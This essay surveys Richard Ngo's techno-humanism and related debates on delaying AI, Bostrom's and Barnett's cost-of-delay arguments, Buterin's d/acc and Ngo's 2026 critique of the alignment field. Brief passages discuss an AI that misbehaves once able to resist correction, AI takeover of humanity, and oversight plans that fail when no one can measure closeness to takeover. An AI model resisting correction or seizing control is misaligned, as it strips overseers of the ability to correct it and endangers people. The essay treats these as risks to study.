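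Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up mediation, but people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on participants' behalf. This could include far more people, but it brings back the principal-agent problem, because a busy citizen would have trouble checking what a representative had conceded.

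These results are encouraging for Ngo's purposes, but early. They show that researchers can measure whether a procedure helps people agree, and can improve the procedure. But they come from short sessions among strangers with nothing at stake, and reaching agreement in a parliament or a peace negotiation would be much harder.

### How to count the cost of delay

Ngo's proposals so far are ones a techno-optimist could welcome, but the two camps disagree when safety requires slower progress. Techno-optimists say delay causes millions of deaths, and Ngo agrees that politicians ignore these deaths. Techno-humanists measure the harm from recklessness in "expected fractions of humanity's entire future". "Expected" means weighted by probability, so raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts as losing one percent of everything the future might contain.

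Bostrom once estimated that the future could hold more than 10^23 lives if humanity spreads into space, so many that any number of deaths today looks trivial by comparison. Ngo accepts that, on purely numerical grounds, future lives far outweigh present ones. He still distrusts this reasoning, even though it favours the caution he recommends, because people have used the same reasoning to justify centralised power, totalitarianism and atrocities. With 10^23 lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive. Someone could therefore justify almost any cruelty by claiming that it made extinction slightly less likely.

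Ngo concludes that people should be extremely careful about letting such arguments override well-tested principles, but he doesn't rule it out. He wants the two camps to cooperate where possible, since he thinks they disagree more about the order of the steps than about the goal. He gives no rule for cases where cooperation fails.

Some of the difficulty disappears if one leaves future generations out. The following calculation is purely illustrative. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and extinction would kill them all. A delay breaks even when

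reduction in extinction risk = lives lost to the delay ÷ 8 billion.

If a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths, it breaks even when it cuts the risk by 0.125 percentage points. If it leads to 60 million, it must cut the risk by 0.75 points. The higher toll is close to the number of people who die worldwide each year, so reaching it would mean that AI could have prevented nearly all of those deaths. On these figures, a fairly small reduction in risk is enough to justify caution, even without counting 10^23 future people.

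The calculation assumes that a year's delay would reduce the risk, which it might not. Researchers might use the year to make AI safer, but they might also waste it, or a less careful rival might use it to catch up, in which case the delay would lead to more deaths and increase the danger. The calculation also ignores animals and future people, the other catastrophes that AI might prevent, and outcomes in which people survive but lose control. It counts every death equally, although ordinary deaths are mostly among the old and extinction would kill children too.

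In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops a fuller version that also counts only people now alive. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

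That figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. A 50 percent risk would be acceptable on those terms, but waiting a year would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk to 40 percent. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow. In many scenarios he recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

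The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading gives too little weight to the pause, but the simple model deserves suspicion. Even at a 96 percent risk of universal death, launching still comes out ahead of never launching in it, because a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 56 years. Very long lives dominate this calculation much as very large numbers of future people dominate the one that counts them, so Ngo's distrust should extend to both.

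### Barnett's case for accelerating

Matthew Barnett made the case for speed in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January 2026. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would laugh at anyone who defended a war or a housing law on such grounds. He also rejects the comparison between AI and an asteroid, because an asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of their own. That would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but in his view not an astronomical one.

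Barnett therefore weighs present lives against present lives. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would reject a decade's delay that cut it by one. The illustrative figures agree with him on both. A decade at 10 million lives a year would have to buy a reduction of 1.25 points, and at 60 million a year, 7.5 points. (He says that a decade's delay would cost nearly a billion lives, which is too high, since at Bostrom's rate about 620 million people would die of all causes in that time.)

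Barnett favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and says that recent models already behave ethically in the vast majority of conversations. This argument is good for failures that people can notice and survive, but much weaker for an AI that misbehaves only once it has enough power to resist correction, since nobody could then use the lesson. A commenter also pointed out that if society learns by adapting to technology, faster change leaves it less time to adapt. That objection has some merit, since AI research is speeding up.

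Another commenter, David Denkenberger, challenged the claim that replacement by AI would be only a local disaster. He argued that the difference in value would be enormous unless a universe run by AIs were worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, so the gain would be brief by cosmic standards. Denkenberger answered that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would leave the stakes astronomical. He may be right, but Ngo worries about this sort of calculation.

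Although Barnett and Ngo reach different conclusions, both are wary of calculations about the far future and start from a presumption in favour of liberty. They disagree most about whether extra time would improve safety, which depends on what researchers and governments would do with it.

### What Ngo asks of each camp

Ngo asks techno-optimists to be more ambitious. They believe technology can overcome any obstacle, and he wants them to apply that confidence to problems that have hardly improved for centuries, above all the quality of political decisions. He also asks them to trust that growth will survive setbacks. He argues that progress has accelerated for thousands of years, even though techno-optimists see stagnation everywhere, and that AI is likely to accelerate it again. He therefore compares slowing AI to braking before a sharp bend. Andreessen could reply that long-term growth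 doesn't guarantee progress in a particular field. Nuclear power, for example, stalled for decades in many countries while the world economy kept growing.

Ngo wants his fellow techno-humanists to offer a vision that people would fight for. He admits that a list of promising institutions isn't one, and that he hasn't described what a civilisation would be like if it consistently made sensible decisions. Andreessen's cheap energy and 50 billion people are much easier to picture. Ngo also tells techno-humanists to take the record of techno-optimism more seriously. People underrate future breakthroughs partly because describing one in advance is often much of the work of making it, and they underrate liberty because nobody can list beforehand what free people will discover. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology should therefore assume that they are underestimating what would be lost.

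### Three objections

Some readers see no need for a new term. Noah Smith shares the LessWrong commenter's view that techno-optimism is already humanist, and wrote in Noahpinion that "techno-optimism is humanism". Smith values technology because it gives societies more choices and he wants people to have what they want. He acknowledges that societies can choose badly, and says that China's digital surveillance tests his optimism. His humanism is as sincere as Ngo's, and their views barely differ on most technologies. But having more options serves people only while people do the choosing, and AI agents may come to do much of it. Ngo has mostly added a condition to humanist techno-optimism rather than founded a rival to it. Jason Crawford, whom the commenter offered as a model, has since used the term "techno-humanism" himself.

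Another commenter objected to labels themselves, arguing that people can recognise that technological progress is often good without calling themselves techno-optimists, and that once they are attached to the name they may stop looking for evidence against the view. Ngo's proposal carries the same risk, since "humanism" is hard to oppose and he openly wants a vision that inspires loyalty. To his credit, he treats techno-optimism as a view that was right for most of history and stopped being right when circumstances changed. Techno-humanists could treat their own view the same way by saying what would change their minds. For instance, good evidence that pauses make AI more dangerous ought to make them favour speed.

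The hardest objection came from a third commenter, who asked whether humanism contributes to the mistreatment of animals. The commenter also suggested that something like humanism had helped make the slave trade and the Holocaust possible. That historical claim is weak as it stands, because the perpetrators denied their victims' full humanity, which a consistent humanist would condemn. The objection about animals is stronger. Harari says humanists judge everything by its effect on *Homo sapiens*, and by that standard a factory farm that supplies cheap meat may count as a success.

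Ngo uses factory farming as his main example of exploitation, so he plainly does not want techno-humanism to permit it. Yet he asks technology to serve "our values", and most people's values have so far allowed them to buy factory-farmed meat. He could reply that humans decide what matters but are not the only beings who matter. He could also predict that people who understood their own values better would reject factory farming, but that may be wrong. Better deliberation might not help either, because animals cannot submit opinions to a tool like the Habermas Machine.

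## Similar proposals and Ngo's later views, 2023 to 2026

Vitalik Buterin published his own reply to Andreessen, "My techno-optimism", in November 2023, about a month after Ngo's. He too admires technology and thinks delaying it leads to deaths, but makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that could displace humans. Buterin wants people to be choosier about which technologies they speed up, whereas Ngo wants them to understand their values better.

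### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his proposal d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also offers "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He wants to accelerate technologies that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He favours infrastructure that keeps working when the wider network fails to defend against large physical threats, and air filtration, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks to defend against microscopic ones. In computing, he separates cyber defence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, from information defence, where they may not. Cryptography helps with cyber defence. For information defence, he likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

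He also prefers defences that don't require a central authority to decide who deserves protection. An air filter protects everyone in the room, while surveillance cameras protect people only if their operators behave well.

This is easier to act on than Ngo's programme. A funder can support air filters without a theory of human values, and people who disagree about almost everything else still want to avoid infection. The test is least useful for AI itself, whose offense-defense balance Ngo thought nobody could predict. Buterin admits that d/acc does not settle what to do about superintelligence. He tentatively suggests that humans keep up by working more closely with AI and eventually linking their brains to computers, which is closer to Harari's techno-humanism than to Ngo's.

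Buterin mentions several other responses to Andreessen, but not Ngo's. Andreessen himself seems never to have answered Ngo in public.

### Crawford's manifesto of the same name

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, began publishing *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in instalments in 2024. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he calls techno-humanism a type of humanism, which he defines, following the psychologist Steven Pinker, as "the goal of maximizing human flourishing", including life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge and love. Crawford adds a love of humanity and a reverence for what people have made, which he traces back to Sophocles. He does not mention Ngo when he gives this definition.

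Crawford starts from a list of good things and defends the progress that supplies them, while Ngo starts from the claim that people understand their values poorly. Hardly anyone would object to Crawford's list, but it doesn't settle how much freedom to give up for health. An AI that made decisions for people would constantly face such trade-offs.

Crawford takes AI risk more seriously than Andreessen does. His 2023 essay "Four lenses on AI risks" compares AI to ordinary software, a complex system, the agent in a principal-agent problem (a comparison Ngo also makes), and a separate, more advanced species. But Crawford generally treats safety as a product of progress, and calls his outlook "solutionism", meaning that people should admit to problems and expect to solve them. Ngo could accept that for most technologies, but he worries that with AI agents, people may lose the power to apply the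 solution.

### The promised sequel and the "third wave"

At the end of *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, Ngo said that his next post would defend an "understanding-first approach" to the biggest questions facing humanity, and that he would also return to Harari's ideas. Neither follow-up seems to have appeared in the form he described. The closest to the first is a draft curriculum called *Understanding Intelligent Agency*, which Ngo had shared by September 2026 as a sketch of a new scientific paradigm for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. However, the curriculum is about agents in general, while the 2023 essay had promised a view of where humanity is going.

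Ngo also wrote more about politics. In July 2024 he argued on LessWrong that the AI safety community tended to seek power, and that this would provoke resistance. He developed the theme later that year in a talk in Boston at EA Global, an effective altruism conference.

Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, a few people worked out the main ideas. In the second wave they mobilised, and this period included the founding of OpenAI and of DeepMind's AGI safety team. In the third, the movement began to affect the whole world, through events such as the launch of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective altruist donor. Ngo thought the movement now needed people of good character more than people who aimed for the largest possible effect, because a movement that shapes national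 policy can do far more damage than a start-up that fails.

He used environmentalism as a warning for AI safety. He said environmentalists had blocked nuclear power, made clean energy harder to build, and delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He could imagine AI safety doing similar harm by accelerating AI, or by centralising control over it so much that a takeover became easier.

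The most useful part of the talk distinguishes two fears about AI. People who notice that technology lets a talented few affect billions of others tend to see the risk as anarchy, such as terrorists with engineered viruses, and want central control. Those who notice how much bureaucracy has grown tend to see the risk as concentrated power and want decentralisation. Ngo leaned towards the second group but thought both had a point. He wanted AI governance to resemble the American constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He also hoped governments would use AI themselves, for instance to get neutral opinions on political disputes, which continues his 2023 interest in better collective decisions.

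His evidence was looser than his distinction. Ngo blamed European regulation for the gap between American and European growth, but a commenter pointed out that population explained nearly all of it. From 2000 to 2022 the American economy grew by about 55 percent and Europe's by 35. America's population grew by about 20 percent and Europe's by 5. With Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown by

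1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 − 1 ≈ 36 percent.

Ngo had also associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans. Another commenter replied that the American left fears concentrated power too, citing its campaigns to break up technology companies. Ngo accepted that this might change how the two camps line up.

### Ideas from the American right

Ngo posted the transcript in 2025 and described himself to a commenter as right-wing in the MAGA sense, not just the libertarian one. That July he published *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, which sets out three right-wing positions that he thinks people working on AGI underrate.

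The first comes from the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, who claims that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life only because differences in ability between groups are taboo. Ngo agrees and goes further, saying that existing differences "pale in comparison" to those he expects in future. Cofnas believes that genes partly explain gaps in average test scores between racial groups, a claim that most geneticists consider unsupported. Ngo's point about AI doesn't depend on this claim, because machines could outperform people whether or not it is true. An egalitarian can also answer that equal rights never depended on equal ability, since more intelligent people don't get extra votes. This argument may persuade people, but it might not persuade an AI that doesn't need them.

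Ngo also draws on nationalism, and one commenter replied that the group worth preserving should be larger than a single nation. He concludes that right-wing politics is best equipped to deal with AI. Several readers doubted this. One argued that advanced AI would make it necessary to redistribute wealth within and between countries, which right-wing governments usually oppose. Another preferred classical liberalism, as the only framework that people with very different views might agree on. That is close to the liberty Ngo had praised in 2023. In the comments on *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, another reader asked whether the ideas needed a political label, since it turned any discussion of them into a political statement. The objection has some force because Ngo's talk had warned against letting AI safety become as polarised as American politics.

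### "What just happened?"

In 2026 Ngo began *What just happened?*, a planned five-post series on LessWrong about the last decade of alignment research. In the first post, he says that the field's plan was "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", or improving AI's safety faster than its abilities. He argues that the field mostly did the opposite, while some of its members gained a great deal of power. He calls this habit of producing the reverse of one's stated goals "pessimization".

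Ngo describes a mistake he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that something will happen anyway, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up as one of its main causes. One of his examples is Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a board seat. It gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had warned about AGI for years. OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, so the OpenAI grant looked like 3 percent of the total. According to press reports, though, they donated only $133 million, which makes Open Philanthropy's share more than 20 percent.

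The second post of *What just happened?* makes the same case about research. Around 2018 Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike proposed ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. In practice they worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. This also made language models much more pleasant to use. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the effort to build larger models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Other safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, a web-browsing model, hoping that access to information would make it more honest. A member of that team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving moved to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model, and Amodei left to co-found Anthropic.

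Researchers often defended such work by warning of an "overhang". If they held back, unused chips and ideas would pile up, and a later developer might combine them in a sudden and dangerous leap. Ngo thinks people applied this argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other input would keep progress slow. If everyone does that, no input is left to slow progress.

Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so much of this is firsthand, and he criticizes himself too. But he relies heavily on memory and did not show most of the people he discusses what he had written about them before he published it. After publication, he withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. He also reports that Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2.

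Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. Ngo replies that human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, trained with RLHF to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But OpenAI's main comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, not with a version trained on good examples, so it is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument than Ngo supposes. The broader claim, that safety researchers did much of the work behind modern chatbots, does not depend on this.

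Ngo thinks that people who achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that never holds them to account. He doesn't say that faster AI has definitely been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to add up consequences on that scale. He wants researchers to choose as though many others will copy them, to say publicly what would change their minds, and to be willing sometimes to give up money and influence.

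He applies the same criticism to attempts to make the US government take AGI more seriously, which he lists first among current strategies likely to repeat past mistakes. He gives some of his reasons in the first post and the full argument in the last. Efforts to recruit powerful people in Silicon Valley had helped bring about OpenAI, nearly the opposite of what the recruiters wanted. Politics is also more adversarial than research, so well-meant interventions backfire more easily. Justified trust between the main actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China, is the only governance goal he considers reliable enough to plan around. He gives Buterin's d/acc partial credit because defences against cyberattacks and disease are fairly safe bets, but warns that people in biodefence can persuade themselves to make pathogens more dangerous.

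A LessWrong reader answered that government may be one of the few ways to restrain a company such as xAI, which shows less interest in safety than its competitors. Trust works only between parties that want to be trusted, so Ngo still has no answer to careless rivals.

### Replies to the series

Many readers welcomed the history but disputed Ngo's conclusions. Several asked what would have happened otherwise. One suggested that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. In that case, the bad result would not prove that anyone chose badly. Another thought the world was better off with Anthropic, a leading company that worries about AI takeover and might support a pause. Ngo replied that he would feel better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

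Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the field, thought Ngo was too kind to its founders. MIRI had once planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI, and Wei Dai argued that a larger grant would have paid for that. Ngo answered that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand how agents work, and MIRI would have gone no further without that understanding. They also disagreed about how long MIRI kept to the plan.

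Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, raised the practical difficulty that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group noticed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group kept quiet about these and worked on other things, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Kulveit added that Ngo's example of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo, got attention because he had worked at OpenAI, which a still more principled person might never have joined. Ngo conceded that his own prominence also came from having worked there. He said he was writing for a small number of potential leaders, whose example would make it easier for others to follow.

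Other readers doubted that integrity would solve the problem. They argued that people can reason their way to a convenient idea of integrity as easily as to a convenient forecast, and that people disagree about whether integrity forbids working on AI at all. Someone replied that once a community has adopted rules, they are at least harder to revise than predictions about consequences, which change all the time.

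The only branch of alignment that Ngo can recommend without reservation is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. The most damaging criticism of his techno-humanist project was that a deep theory of intelligence might help people build more powerful AI, which is what he blames others for doing. Ngo admitted that this was "a deep gap that I'll need to bridge somehow". Another commenter noted that atomic physics led to the bomb, while tinkering produced penicillin and the printing press. Ngo's 2023 essay had the same weakness, because he expected a better understanding of minds to make AI trustworthy but didn't ask who else would use that understanding.

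The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise very capable AI, defended a more gradual approach in which researchers keep each generation of AI from taking over while preparing for the next. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would seem to work until it failed. He compared this to a British governor in India, who stayed in control only as long as the much larger population remained divided.

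### What stayed the same and what changed

Ngo has feared centralised power since at least 2023, when he warned that people had used the size of humanity's future to justify totalitarianism. In 2026 he still worried more about governments and companies using AI to concentrate power than about terrorists, so he doubted that banning models with downloadable weights would reliably do good. He still wants a deeper science, but its subject has shifted. In 2023 he wanted to study voting, bargaining and institutions alongside artificial minds. By 2026 he was mostly writing about the nature of agents, and his interest in institutions had become a study of how one community went wrong.

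Ngo lost confidence in the people he had expected to do this work. In October 2023 he wrote that the outlook he was recommending was common among effective altruists. In his talk a year later he said "I love the AI safety community", while also listing the harm it might do. By August 2026 he blamed effective altruist reasoning for much of the damage and wrote that alignment researchers had "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He still considered them more thoughtful about their effect on the world than any group of similar size.

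Ngo acted on this view in September 2026. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, an office that houses several AI safety organisations, including METR. He called Christiano a brilliant researcher but expected the appointment to help OpenAI deflect criticism. Ngo said that fear of offending OpenAI's executives had governed much of what he did when he worked there.

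Ngo's view of slowing AI down changed less than his view of the people who might do it. In 2023 he compared slower progress to careful braking before a bend. In 2026 he still thought a pause "could be extremely good", but said that almost nobody was distinguishing good ways of carrying it out from very bad ones. He admired Pause AI activists for their courage and was more hopeful about them than about the rest of the field, but he did not trust them to tell a policy that slows AI from one that gives a government dictatorial power.
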